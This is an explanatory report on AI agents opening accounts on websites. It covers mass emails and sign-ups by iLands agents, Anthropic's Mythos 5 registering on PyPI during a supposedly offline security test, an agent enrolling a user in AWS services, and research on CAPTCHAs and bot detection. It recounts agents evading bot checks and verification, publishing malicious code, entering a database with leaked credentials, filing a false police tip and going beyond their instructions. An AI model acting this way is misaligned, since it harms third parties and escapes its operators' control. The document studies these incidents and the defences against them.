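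Michael Szell (2026) wrote on the server datasci.social on 30 August that attempted sign-ups had risen by more than 1,000% in recent weeks because of AI bots. The server added the rule "Only human users", although he expected the bots to ignore it. The rule makes the server's position clear to agents that read the terms and to their operators.

On 7 September, jaz (2026), an administrator of the Welsh server toot.wales, described an AI agent that had tried to create an account and then appealed against its suspension. The agent wrote, "I believe I was compliant with your policies", and argued that it had done none of the things the policy prohibited, such as copying content from elsewhere or posting automatically under hashtags. It also emailed the server's help line. jaz called this being "rules-lawyered".

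An appeal is a legitimate response to a suspension, and the agent does not seem to have tried to return under another name. It may even have been right about the wording of the policy. But the administrator had to answer both the appeal and the email after the server's staff had already decided they didn't want the account. An agent can write such messages with almost no effort, so its persistence is more of a burden than a person's would be.

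Neither Szell nor jaz mentioned iLands. The connection comes from a moderator of the server wandering.shop, who posts as Managing Barista and Janitor (2026). On 14 September the moderator wrote that somebody had pointed out sign-up spam on other servers, and that this had led to Smith's article about iLands. The moderator's server had avoided the spam because newcomers must ask to join. The moderator's report is second-hand, and Smith's article is about emails, not Mastodon accounts.

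Automated sign-ups also came from at least one other source. IFTAS's *"Boom Protocol" Spam* (2026), a notice from an organisation that supports volunteer moderators, describes the bulk creation of accounts connected to the name "BoomProtocolProbe". One administrator rejected dozens by hand, then set up a filter that blocked 59 attempts in about eight hours. The account fediversereport, which covers Mastodon and related networks, had already warned that AI bots were overwhelming the application process. Some iLands agents may have tried to join Mastodon servers, but the published posts do not show how many did, and jaz's agent could have belonged to anyone.

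The evidence for accounts on other sites is better. iLands reported on its website on 23 October that 5,210 of its 77,508 active agents had posted, interacted or updated a profile on Twitter through a connected account. It does not say whether the agents, their users or the company opened those accounts. The site also links to an agent's adventure for sale on itch.io, a marketplace for independent games, and to a novel on Amazon. A seller needs a way to receive money, so a person probably helped with at least some of these.

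One agent has a DEV.to account under the name favour_ilands. In *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source* (2026), it says it is an AI agent on iLands and contrasts itself with the agents that emailed strangers, because it writes "where people came looking". It then invites readers to send it claims to check by email. A post on a public blogging site is less intrusive than an email, though it serves much the same purpose.

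### Who set the goal, and whether it was publicity

Smith asked Tang for comment before publishing but received none. After the complaints spread, Tang apologised to Sebo on Twitter and said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". The company added an unsubscribe option, and Koebler confirmed that it worked. The company also said it was reviewing limits on how often agents could write and controls to stop further contact.

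PawLogic can be responsible even if the statement is true. Users created the agents, but PawLogic supplied the email addresses and designed an economy in which the agents needed income, so no one had to tell each agent to write to strangers. The press release describes scarcity as "a natural constraint rather than a forced script", but the company decided how many tokens an agent received and what happened when they ran out. It had already imposed a daily limit on transfers between agents, so it could have limited emails before people complained.

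Some users also objected to this pressure. The *Petition for Meaningful Changes to iLands*, published in the name of the platform's users and agents, asks the company to review the systems that make it hard for agents to stay active and not to judge an agent's value only by how much money it can spend.

The emails also brought iLands a lot of attention, which raises the suspicion that they were a publicity stunt. The company has certainly used the attention on its website, which features Pip, an agent that wrote to the philosopher Henry Shevlin and got a paid commission, and links to posts about it by the betting site Polymarket. The site also features Zack Addy, who wrote a letter to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord that Ord shared. Another agent, Arden, earned $25 through what the site calls its "First Paycheck program" for a history of a railway tunnel. The company was therefore encouraging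 outside income by October, whatever it had told the agents in early September.

PawLogic had a second motive for letting agents deal with real people. According to its press release, the company plans to train future models on records of the agents' behaviour and of who paid them. Strangers' replies would therefore be valuable to PawLogic even without press coverage.

None of this shows that the company planned the emails. Thousands of agents with similar models, the same need for money and the same email tool could be expected to send many similar messages without coordination. The emails Sebo received fit that explanation, since nearly all of them began with his research on AI consciousness, an obvious subject for an agent looking for a sympathetic reader. The mostly hostile press coverage and the unsubscribe link, which made later emails easier to stop, also suggest that the company had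 no such plan. Most likely, PawLogic built a system that made mass emailing probable, did too little to prevent it, and promoted the cases that turned out well. By October it was also praising a songwriter agent named Rob for choosing "an open door over cold outreach", on the same web page as Pip and Zack Addy.

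## Sign-ups nobody asked for: a software-index account in an Anthropic test and AWS services on a user's machine

Most of the agents described so far opened accounts that their operators wanted or could have expected, but two cases reported in 2026 involved sign-ups that the operators did not expect. During a security test that was meant to be offline, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 registered on a public software site and published malicious code there. In the other case, a user asked an agent to repair a computer, and it also enrolled him in services from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business.

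### What the security test allowed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) first described the PyPI case on 30 July. Anthropic regularly uses "capture the flag" exercises to test how well its models can break into computer systems. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag, from another machine on a simulated network. The evaluation firm Irregular built the exercise in this case. Anthropic told Mythos 5 in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company knew about had left the connection open.

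Mythos 5 found a document that told the fictional company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist. Most software for the Python programming language comes from PyPI, a public index where anyone with an account can publish. The model planned to publish a malicious package under the missing name and wait for the company's simulated machines to install it, so it needed a PyPI account.

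The prompt neither asked for the account nor ruled it out. It did not specify a method or list the systems the model could access. Anthropic is unsure whether the exercise's designers intended the package as a solution, but considers it plausible. If the simulation had contained its own copy of PyPI, registering there would have been an ordinary step. But the prompt stated that there would be no internet access, so it could hardly have authorised an account on the real site.

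### The registration

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, follows the run through 1,881 numbered actions. Mythos 5 reached the internet at action 30 and chose the package plan between actions 60 and 69. At action 81 it ran into PyPI's bot protection and noted that this "smells like the REAL internet". It worked on getting past the check and eventually got an account.

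The email address PyPI required was harder to get, because PyPI rejected some providers and others required a phone number. The model tried many email services between actions 85 and 300, then looked for a phone number until about action 560. When free phone services failed, it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and searched for cryptocurrency to buy a number, but that also failed. It finally found a free, disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

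Mythos 5 published its package at around action 1,400, so about 70% of the run fell between choosing the plan and carrying it out. Anthropic's timeline doesn't mark the anti-bot check as a separate period and leaves most of the actions between 560 and 1,395 unlabelled.

A phone check stopped o3 on Partiful in 2025, and phone checks at some email providers also stopped this much more capable model. But PyPI relied on email addresses and did not ask for a phone number, so the model needed only one email provider that didn't require a phone check.

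The Village agents usually asked someone for help when they got stuck. No one took part in the Mythos 5 run, and nobody at either company was watching it live. An operator who saw the model searching for cryptocurrency would probably have ended the test.

### What the account was used for

The model published three versions of the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages in sealed environments to look for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package within about an hour. The model was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out. Anthropic's July report covers the package's removal but not what PyPI did with the account.

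Anthropic took much longer to notice. It began reviewing its tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day it began the review, found the PyPI case on 24 July, and later notified PyPI. It published the transcript so outsiders can check its account of the run. The evaluation group METR is conducting a separate investigation.

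### Whether the model thought PyPI was real

In July, Anthropic wrote that the model believed the registry was part of the simulation, and it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's statements.

The model's written reasoning at the time was contradictory. Right after it met the anti-bot check, it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates, and partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. Both the certificates and the date were genuine.

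To test this reasoning, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action without the surrounding history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly interpreted only about 1% that way during the run. Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers shortly after it committed to the plan, about 15% by action 250, and close to zero when it published the package.

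In one of these exchanges, about the registration itself, a copy of the model at action 81 put the chance that PyPI was real at 5%. Asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1% or 2%. It said that registering a throwaway account was not the harmful step, and that it would stop if it met identity checks that looked genuine. The researchers asked the question after the actual run, so the original model never made this promise. But it spent some 260 actions trying to satisfy a demand for a phone number, which looks much like a genuine check.

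This account's only purpose was to publish the malicious package. That weakens the argument about the throwaway account, although an unused account on a software index does harm almost nobody. Registering was also the model's best opportunity to find out whether the site was real, but the model never tested that systematically.

When researchers edited the transcript to add signs of a real system, such as production certificates, the model wrote more often that the site might be real but went ahead about as often as before. It gave up its original upload route only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of the reruns.

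In another experiment, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since reading it. Without a reminder, it never stopped. These reruns started from points where the model was already pursuing its plan, so a rule given at the outset might work better. But an agent can take dozens of turns to complete one registration form, and a rule it read before starting may have less effect by the end.

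Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was knowingly dishonest. It describes the model's reasoning as biased and its conduct as reckless, and the long search for a phone number supports both descriptions. The false statement in the prompt explains how the mistake began, but not everything the model did elsewhere. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

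### Anthropic's response and the October report

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a program that detects when a model probes the limits of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The program then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also reassigned teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their usual work.

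Monitoring a model's actions is more reliable here than reading its reasoning. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught behaviour like this. A monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI case, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. In a simulated version of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, versus about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

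The company also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe as the four it had already identified. That search might have missed an ordinary registration on a harmless site.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, sorts milder cases into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. None of the categories is account registration.

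The closest case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that led the blog-comment campaign in the Village. Its task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that its instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data or sending anything destructive, but did not mention other forms. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented tip about seeing somebody who matched "the description", though the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

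Haiku opened no account and entered no personal data, so it followed most of Anthropic's list while doing something Anthropic would surely have forbidden. The list covered registration but not messages that need no account, whereas the AI Village's approval rule covers messages to strangers but not registration. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) mentions a second case, in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step.

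Other models got access without registering. Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. An agent that finds a working token doesn't have to solve a CAPTCHA or enter an emailed code.

Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". It also said that its new tools had blocked every case in the report in testing, and that it was changing how it trains its models. But *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the actions occurred in internal use as well as in tests. The fee case came from a researcher's statistics project, so a ban on live access during evaluations would not have prevented it. For work of that kind, Anthropic is moving its internal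 agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment.

### AWS services on a user's machine

The second case is much smaller and far less well documented. *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Tom Smith, 2026) reports that Christian Posta, a senior executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an AI agent to fix a problem on his machine. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for AWS services he had not requested. He was not sure what else it had changed.

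Smith does not say which agent or services were involved, whose credentials the agent used, or how Posta noticed. The credentials were probably Posta's own. Opening a new AWS account normally requires a payment card and phone verification, which an agent repairing a computer would have struggled to complete unseen. But developers' computers often store keys that let programs act on an existing AWS account. An agent running under the user's login can often read those keys and could then enable a service with a command or two. AWS charges for many services by use, so Posta may have learned of them from a bill or an automatic email, but that is a guess.

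Solo.io also has a commercial reason to tell the story, which it uses to explain why it built agentdesktop, a free tool released on 3 September that controls what AI agents may do on employees' laptops. The company tells two other stories alongside it. In one, Claude changed settings on a computer belonging to the husband of the company's chief executive, who didn't find out for days. In the other, the chief architect wanted to leave an agent running overnight but worried that it might do something destructive. Nathan Pearce, a strategist at Solo.io, said of all three that the agent "did work nobody saw and nobody had agreed to", although in the architect's story the agent had not yet done anything. Posta's experience is believable, but one anecdote cannot show how often agents do this.

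Posta had asked for repairs. If the problem had involved a program that depended on AWS, the agent might have had a reason to enable something on AWS, but it should still have asked before committing him to a paid service.

### A new identity and an existing one

Mythos 5 had no PyPI account and had to create one, which let PyPI check it at sign-up. The model needed hundreds of actions to get past those checks. PyPI could also review what the new account published, and it removed the package long before Anthropic knew the account existed. The model harmed strangers, above all the company whose database it entered.

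Posta's agent did not need a new identity. If it used his stored keys, AWS received valid requests from an existing customer and had no reason to be suspicious. Any charges would go to Posta, who was also the only person likely to object. The agents Kuro and AdamAI had to ask their operators to solve a CAPTCHA, so the operators learned about the sign-up. An agent that uses its user's existing account may not need to ask for help, in which case the user learns of the new service only by looking for it.

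Solo.io's tool could narrow this gap by applying one company-wide policy to several coding agents, for example denying them access to folders that hold keys or limiting which sites they can contact. A rule that kept the agent away from Posta's AWS keys would probably have prevented the enrolment. It would also have blocked any AWS work he did want, unless he approved it separately.

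## How websites respond to agents that register

The people who run a website rarely know what an agent's operator asked it to do. They can see its IP address, how its browser behaves, what it posts and sometimes what it says about itself. In the recorded cases, their response depends mostly on which of these signals they act on and how early.

### Refusal before an account exists

Many sign-ups failed before the agent had an account. Reddit blocked the networks used by GPT-4o, the survey team and the poverty campaign, and GitHub refused Tenner's data-centre address. CAPTCHAs stopped Tenner at Substack, and a text-message check stopped o3 at Partiful. At this stage a site can judge a visitor only by its network address, its browser, and whether it can supply something that programs tend to lack, such as a phone number. None of these shows why the visitor wants an account. Honest agents also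 have no chance to identify themselves as agents, which was Tenner's complaint.

These checks also burden people. Since version 4.2, Mastodon has let server administrators require a CAPTCHA when new users confirm their email address. Its documentation warns that the CAPTCHA can make registration much harder for blind people and people with low vision, and that some people will object to a central CAPTCHA company on privacy grounds. Address blocks can also affect people, such as those whose employer routes their traffic through a data centre.

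### Suspension and hidden restriction

Once an agent has registered, a site has more information about it. Static.app suspended the agents' account immediately, Reddit suspended o1 after a few comments, and Twitter suspended Gemini 2.5 Pro after it tweeted a password. Twitter also flagged Kuro's account after two posts, and toot.wales suspended an agent, which then appealed. The sites probably relied on the speed and content of the posts, along with the address and browser details they already had, but none has published its reasons.

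Wrongly suspending a person's account does more harm than wrongly refusing to create one, because the person may lose messages, followers and any other accounts that depend on the login. A bot that says it is a bot may be suspended for saying so, as o1 may have been.

Hacker News hid Tenner's posts from everyone else, and some of o1's Reddit comments were likewise visible only to o1. X (formerly Twitter) lists filtering an account's posts out of search results among the penalties in its *Automation rules*. A site benefits from hiding posts without notice because a spammer who isn't told has no reason to open another account. But a person whose posts are hidden by mistake doesn't know there is anything to appeal.

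### Removal by moderators

Moderators judge posts by their content and by their community's rules. The Lemmy server lemmy.world deleted one of Tenner's posts because the account was less than seven days old, and Wikipedia's editors banned Tom after finding that an AI agent had written its articles. Age limits are easy to apply, but they block genuine newcomers along with new bots. Reading an article and checking its sources is much fairer but takes far longer.

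Moderation takes a lot of work even without AI agents. According to Reddit, its volunteer moderators removed more than 81 million posts and comments between July and December 2025. Automated tools handled 68.6% of these removals, which leaves roughly 25 million for people. The total includes posts that were off-topic or badly formatted, so it doesn't measure bot activity, but every post from an agent adds to the moderators' work. The Next Web (2026) reported in August that Reddit was introducing Rules Hub, which uses language models to judge whether a post fits the intent of a community's rule. Reddit had already tested it in more than 700 communities. It should save moderators time, though the posts it checks will often have been written by another model.

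### How well the checks work

Two groups of researchers tested current defences against browser agents in 2026. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents against four defences. hCaptcha and Google's reCAPTCHA v2 can set picture puzzles. reCAPTCHA v3 shows the visitor nothing and gives each visit a score between 0 and 1. Cloudflare's Turnstile checks the browser in the background, sometimes with a checkbox.

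The researchers built seven login pages with different settings of these defences and gave six of the agents, as their makers supply them, 20 attempts at each page. They checked every result themselves instead of relying on the agents' reports. The results varied so much that an average would mean little:

- Manus, a commercial agent, failed all 20 attempts on every page.
- Comet, the AI browser from Perplexity, declined to fill in the login forms at all, citing concerns about bypassing authentication.
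- Two hosted agents with built-in CAPTCHA solving got past the puzzle-based checks. BrowserOS often found the check but could not complete it.
- Only one agent, the browser extension NanoBrowser, consistently passed reCAPTCHA v3.

The agents still failed to solve some of the hardest picture puzzles. Earlier research cited in the paper suggests this is because models often describe the right object but then click the wrong spot.

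In a second experiment, the researchers changed the browser setup of four agents that reCAPTCHA v3 had rejected in every earlier trial, and each then got through at least 18 times out of 20. They also ran two agents with four different language models, 100 attempts each. The agents finished the login form in between 55% and 99% of attempts, and reCAPTCHA v3 accepted every login they completed.

Ousat and colleagues tested seven paid CAPTCHA-solving services. All seven passed every reCAPTCHA v2 trial, but they averaged only 23% against reCAPTCHA v3. The researchers conclude that a solved puzzle is weak evidence that a visitor is human, and recommend tying a site's trust to a device or account so that nobody can transfer it. That would also make sites harder to use for people with old or unusual devices.

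The silent kind of check is already the most common of the four. The researchers found at least one of these defences on 35,786 of the 350,174 home pages they examined, and 67% of those had reCAPTCHA v3. The share of sites that use one is higher, because many sites put the check only on a sign-up or login page.

The second study tested whether a site could recognise agents that its defences let in. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six web agents, several older kinds of bot and human visitors to test sites in January and February. The final dataset had 1,383 visits. Two agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence when they used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model.

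The researchers then trained software to identify the type of visitor from a single visit. It was correct 99.3% of the time using every signal, 93.1% using browser details alone, and 59.6% using the network address alone. An agent running on someone's own computer has the same network address as its owner, so address blocks such as Reddit's are imprecise, although agents on rented servers, like those in the Village, are the easiest to spot. Several agents offer a "stealth" mode meant to hide that they are automated, but these modes often made them easier to detect.

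The 99.3% is probably higher than a working website could expect. The software was tested on the same tools it was trained on, and the human visits came from the researchers' own two Linux laptops, so the study doesn't cover the range of phones and browsers people use. Even a small error rate matters when most visitors are people. If 1,000 out of 100,000 sign-ups came from agents, and a detector was wrong about 0.7% of each group, it would catch 993 agents and wrongly flag 693 people.

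In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) recorded how visitors behaved on a shopping site, including their pointer movements and scrolling. Across 720 visits, four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy at separating people, simple bots and agents. None classified a person as a bot or agent, but the test included only 24 human visits, from four people.

Both groups tested models that are now about a year old or older, and newer agents probably do better on puzzles and forms. The detection results may stay accurate longer, because they depend more on the software that runs an agent than on the model.

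### The written rules at X and Reddit

X allows automated accounts but restricts how they connect. Its April 2026 rules forbid "scripting the X website", with permanent suspension as a possible penalty. X also tells developers to use only its official API, not browser automation. An agent that looks at screenshots and clicks is automating the browser, so a Village agent that tweeted this way today would probably be breaking the rules even if its tweets were harmless. Kuro later moved towards the permitted route by requesting an API key.

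An AI bot that replies to people needs X's written approval in advance. Automated replies may go only to users who have asked for them or clearly indicated that they want them, and following an account does not count. One operator may run several automated accounts unless they do much the same thing. X's *Authenticity* (2025) also bans mass-registered accounts and any account that isn't "genuine and transparent" about its source.

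According to X's *About automated account labels*, people create and manage automated accounts, and each one must stay connected to an account run by a human. X lets these accounts carry a label that shows readers which human account that is.

Reddit introduced its own label in 2026. Social Media Today reports that accounts using automation in permitted ways now carry the tag "[App]", and quotes Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman: "If you see that label, you know you're interacting with a machine". Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that the labels began to appear on profiles on 31 March, and that Reddit plans to verify that users are human without making them reveal who they are.

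Reddit has since explained how its sitewide rule against "breaking the site" applies to agents. Its definition of "app" now includes AI agents and any account that a human doesn't operate. Apps must identify themselves and register, and Reddit prohibits creating accounts by automated or "agentic" means. It allows a single labeled automated account to post, but lists using AI to open "dozens or hundreds of accounts" as an example of a violation. This leaves it somewhat unclear whether an agent may open one account and label it properly, though the ban makes no exception for small numbers.

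Other Reddit rules are relevant to plans the Village agents made. *Disrupting Communities* prohibits automated karma manipulation and using new accounts to get around a ban. o1's plan to build up karma by commenting would now be risky even with a label, although it wrote real comments and did not rig votes. The *Responsible Builder Policy* requires explicit approval to use the official API and forbids users from disguising how or why they are using Reddit's data. The Next Web reports that Reddit is restricting the API further and moving outside apps to its own developer platform.

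Both companies therefore leave registration to a person and let the software use the account afterwards. Neither company's rule reliably stops agents from registering, since some agents pass the checks and may never read the terms. The rules mainly affect operators who want to comply, and they give the sites a clear reason to close the accounts of those who don't.

### Sites that want agents

Unlike most websites, Moltbook lets AI agents post and people only read. According to *An AI-only social network now has more than 1.6M 'users'* (Dobuski, 2026), a human operator must tell an agent to sign up. A tweeted code, like the one Binksmith supplied for Claude Sonnet 4.5, then completes the registration.

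The code shows that somebody with a Twitter account has vouched for the newcomer, but not that the newcomer is an AI agent. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACAPTCHA*, an earlier paper from the same university group as *Proof-of-Agentness*, that none of the platforms built for agents can check this. A person or a simple script can pose as an agent, so the number of accounts is a poor guide to how many agents use the site. Moltbook counted more than 1.6 million accounts in early February, but David Holtz of Columbia Business School told Dobuski that only tens of thousands had posted. Karissa Bell, a reporter at Engadget, said nobody knew how closely people were directing the agents.

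Browser Use, a company that makes software for web agents, tried a sign-up challenge meant to "keep humans out and let agents in", which Secilmis describes in *Prove You Are a Robot*. The challenge was a school-level maths problem with the numbers spelled out in a randomly chosen language and the text scrambled with stray symbols and capitals. In one example, a bird flies back and forth between two approaching trains, and the agent has to work out how far it travels. A language model could read the text at once, but a person would probably give up and register in the ordinary way.

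The company retired the test in August 2026. Its users now create an API key and give it to their agent, although an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can use a payment system called x402. Secilmis does not explain the change. One obvious gap in the test was that a person could paste the problem into a chatbot. The company can also use a key to identify the customer responsible for an agent, which it could not do with a solved maths problem.

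Researchers have proposed stronger tests. Xu and colleagues criticise several earlier ones because a ten-line script could pass them. Their own test gives visitors a series of linked steps with a time limit short enough to exclude people. In Xu and Li's simpler later design, the website generates a report of several hundred words from a private set of facts and asks a question about it, so it can check the answer without running a model. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, while two simple scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly. A script that succeeds one time in five would soon get in unless the site also limited attempts or removed its easier questions, as the researchers suggest.

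The test is meant to make each visitor use some computation. A script can send junk with almost none, but a model needed 1,647 tokens (the units of text that models process) on average to answer a question. Xu and Li acknowledge that an agent could pass the test once and leave the rest to a script. One question at sign-up would not have slowed Claude Opus 4.6's mass commenting on ClawPrint. Requiring an answer for each of its 187,270 comments would have used about 308 million tokens, which might have discouraged it, but would also have required extra tokens from every agent that wrote its comments one at a time.

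Other systems verify who is behind a visitor. With Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare supports, an operator registers a public key and its agent signs each request with the matching private key, so a website can confirm which operator's agent is visiting. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on this so that shops can link an agent to the customer it is buying for. These systems don't prove that a language model is involved, because a script can sign requests too, but most websites probably care more about having somebody to hold responsible.

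### Whether a labelled route would help

The best argument for a labelled route is that agents now gain very little by identifying themselves honestly. Of the six web agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested, only ChatGPT Agent identified itself by signing its requests. It got stuck indefinitely at Turnstile, while most of the others got through in at least some configurations. The researchers suspect that some technical detail of its requests was the cause, not necessarily the signature, but identifying itself had clearly not helped. If a site let registered agents in by a separate route, it could treat the remaining automated traffic with more suspicion and might need fewer puzzles for people.

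Readers would benefit as well, because a label is visible on every post, and X's version also shows them whom to complain to.

However, a label does not limit how much an agent posts or make its posts welcome, as the two declared agents found on the EA Forum. A site that admits labelled agents also needs limits on what they can do, such as Reddit's one-account limit or X's approval requirement for reply bots. A community may also reasonably want no agents. Labels would make a ban easier to enforce, but only against agents that follow the rules.

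At present, an operator who labels an agent has to register it, perhaps wait for approval, and accept tighter limits, while an operator who doesn't may get an ordinary account if the agent passes the checks. The label therefore mostly restricts operators who were already behaving well. It could even make undeclared agents more convincing, because Huffman's promise about labelled accounts may lead readers to assume that every unlabelled account belongs to a person. Detection from browser details could make hiding harder if it works as well on ordinary visitors as it did in the researchers' tests, but sites would have to accept that it will sometimes flag people as agents.

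Some operators also want to stay anonymous. Tenner's operator, for example, could not have used X's label, because it displays a human-run account beside the automated one. A site could let operators identify themselves privately and show readers only that the account is automated. Moderators would still have someone to contact about the agent.

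## Which sign-ups the agents' instructions covered and which went beyond them

A label or signed request can show a website who operates an agent, but not whether the operator wanted the account. That depends on the goal and standing rules the operator gave the agent. Even if the operator wanted the account, the site's terms may forbid it. The comparison below covers the main recorded sign-ups and uses "unknown" where no public source gives the answer.

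| Sign-up | Operator's goal | Operator's rules | Site's rules | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustGiving pages, spring 2025 | Needed a way to collect donations | No rule against it | Unknown for AI organisers; pages stayed up | Operator's authority clear; site's position unknown |
| Twitter account, April 2025 | Useful for promotion | No rule against it | Current rules bar browser automation | Within the goal; would probably break today's site rules |
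| o1's Reddit account, April 2025 | Useful for promotion | No rule against it | Reddit suspended it "for being a bot", according to Tekofsky | Within the goal until the suspension |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's TextNow attempts, June 2025 | Useful while the agents sought a venue | Staff told the agents to use a park | Unknown | Outside the goal once the search ended |
| Throwaway Reddit account (attempt), October 2025 | Useful for the benefits campaign | No rule against it | Network block; no account opened | Within the goal, but refused |
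| Substack blogs, November 2025 | Named in the goal | No rule against it | Unknown for AI writers | Operator's authority clear; site's position unknown |
| Accounts for blog comments, November 2025 | Doubtful; Binksmith asked for posts | No rule then; comments would need approval now | Unknown; no source names the blogs | Doubtful |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5's Moltbook account, January 2026 | Useful for promoting the quiz | Binksmith verified the account himself | Site built for agents | Authorised on all three counts |
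| Gemini 3.1 Pro's Moltbook account, 2026 | Useful for promotion | No approval needed to contact AIs | The owner must verify; a stranger did | Within the operator's rules, against the site's |
| Mythos 5's PyPI account, 2026 | Not mentioned; prompt said there was no internet | No limits on method or systems | PyPI removed the malicious package | Not authorised |
| AWS services on Posta's machine, 2026 | Repair of a computer | Unknown | Unknown; the agent probably used Posta's own keys | Not authorised |

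Only Sonnet 4.5's Moltbook account clearly meets all three criteria. Most of what is unknown is about the sites, which seldom publish their reasons for keeping or closing an account.

### What an open-ended goal covers

In April 2025 AI Digest asked the agents to "raise as much money as you can". "As much as you can" describes how hard to try, and the agents could choose their own means only from those AI Digest would expect. Taken literally, the instruction would also cover any account that might bring in another dollar, including the OnlyFans page that viewers talked the agents into attempting, but few people would read an employer's instruction that way.

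The agents' instructions covered the Twitter and Reddit accounts. The FAQ on the AI Village blog describes the agents as able, in principle, to do anything a human can do on a computer, and it mentions their Twitter, Substack and Printful accounts without criticism. The OnlyFans page went beyond the instructions, since staff had to start moderating the chat earlier than planned. GPT-4o's cryptocurrency wallet is harder to judge. It would have helped to collect money, but it was riskier for donors than the existing JustGiving page, and usefulness alone doesn't justify an account that exposes other people to a new risk.

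An agent applying this test has to guess what its operator would expect, and models often guess badly. A rule allowing only the accounts named in the goal would be easier to follow, but it would have barred the JustGiving page, because the fundraising goal didn't specify a website. Without that page, the agents could hardly have collected any money. A workable compromise is for an agent to open the accounts its task clearly needs and to ask about any that are merely useful and would cost money or involve strangers.

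The blog-comment accounts show why an account's purpose matters as much as the account itself. An agent that registers on a platform to answer a blogger there goes only slightly beyond the posts Binksmith had asked for. It goes further if it fills in the same form on many platforms to leave the same story, because it isn't responding to anyone.

Posta's request to fix a problem was much narrower, and a set of cloud services was not part of it.

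The PyPI sign-up went beyond the agent's instructions. As with the fundraiser, the prompt left the method open and an account was a way to reach the goal, but the permission to attack anything depended on the exercise being a simulation, so it did not cover a real website. Mythos 5 recognised this early in the run, when it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet was "surely not the intended solution".

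Anthropic thought in July that Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. Its later experiments partly support this. In a separate incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. When Anthropic reran parts of that transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 responded less reliably, since a reminder about scope lost much of its effect within three turns. Written limits seem to help, but an operator may have to repeat them during a long task.

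### After a site refuses

Only the site can grant an account, even if an operator has told the agent to seek one. If the site refuses, the agent no longer has authority to have that account, however broad its goal. It may still pursue the goal in other ways that its operator allows.

It is less obvious what counts as a refusal. Reddit suspended o1's account specifically, but its network block filtered internet addresses and would also have stopped a person working from the same data centre. That person could reasonably try again from home. The agent that wanted a throwaway account tried the new and old versions of Reddit's site and stopped when both failed, which was a fair way to check whether the block was a fault. The attempt looks worse if the agent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it would have been getting around its reported ban.

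The changes an agent makes between attempts matter more than the number of attempts. If an agent resubmits the same form, or appeals as the one at toot.wales did, the site can still refuse it on the same grounds. Mythos 5 instead got around PyPI's check on email providers by searching until it found one that PyPI had not blocked.

o1's trouble with Twitter falls somewhere in between. AI Digest's profile quotes o1 as saying that it had "continued trying" to log in as @monadguy after Twitter blocked it. It is unclear whose account this was. If it belonged to the Village, the retries did no harm. If it belonged to someone else, o1 should not have been trying to enter it at all.

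Sites sometimes refuse visitors by mistake and rarely explain why, so an agent with an honest purpose may be stopped by a check meant for spammers. That is a good reason to ask its operator or someone at the site to resolve the problem, but it does not entitle the agent to decide for itself that the refusal was an error.

### Silence from staff who can watch

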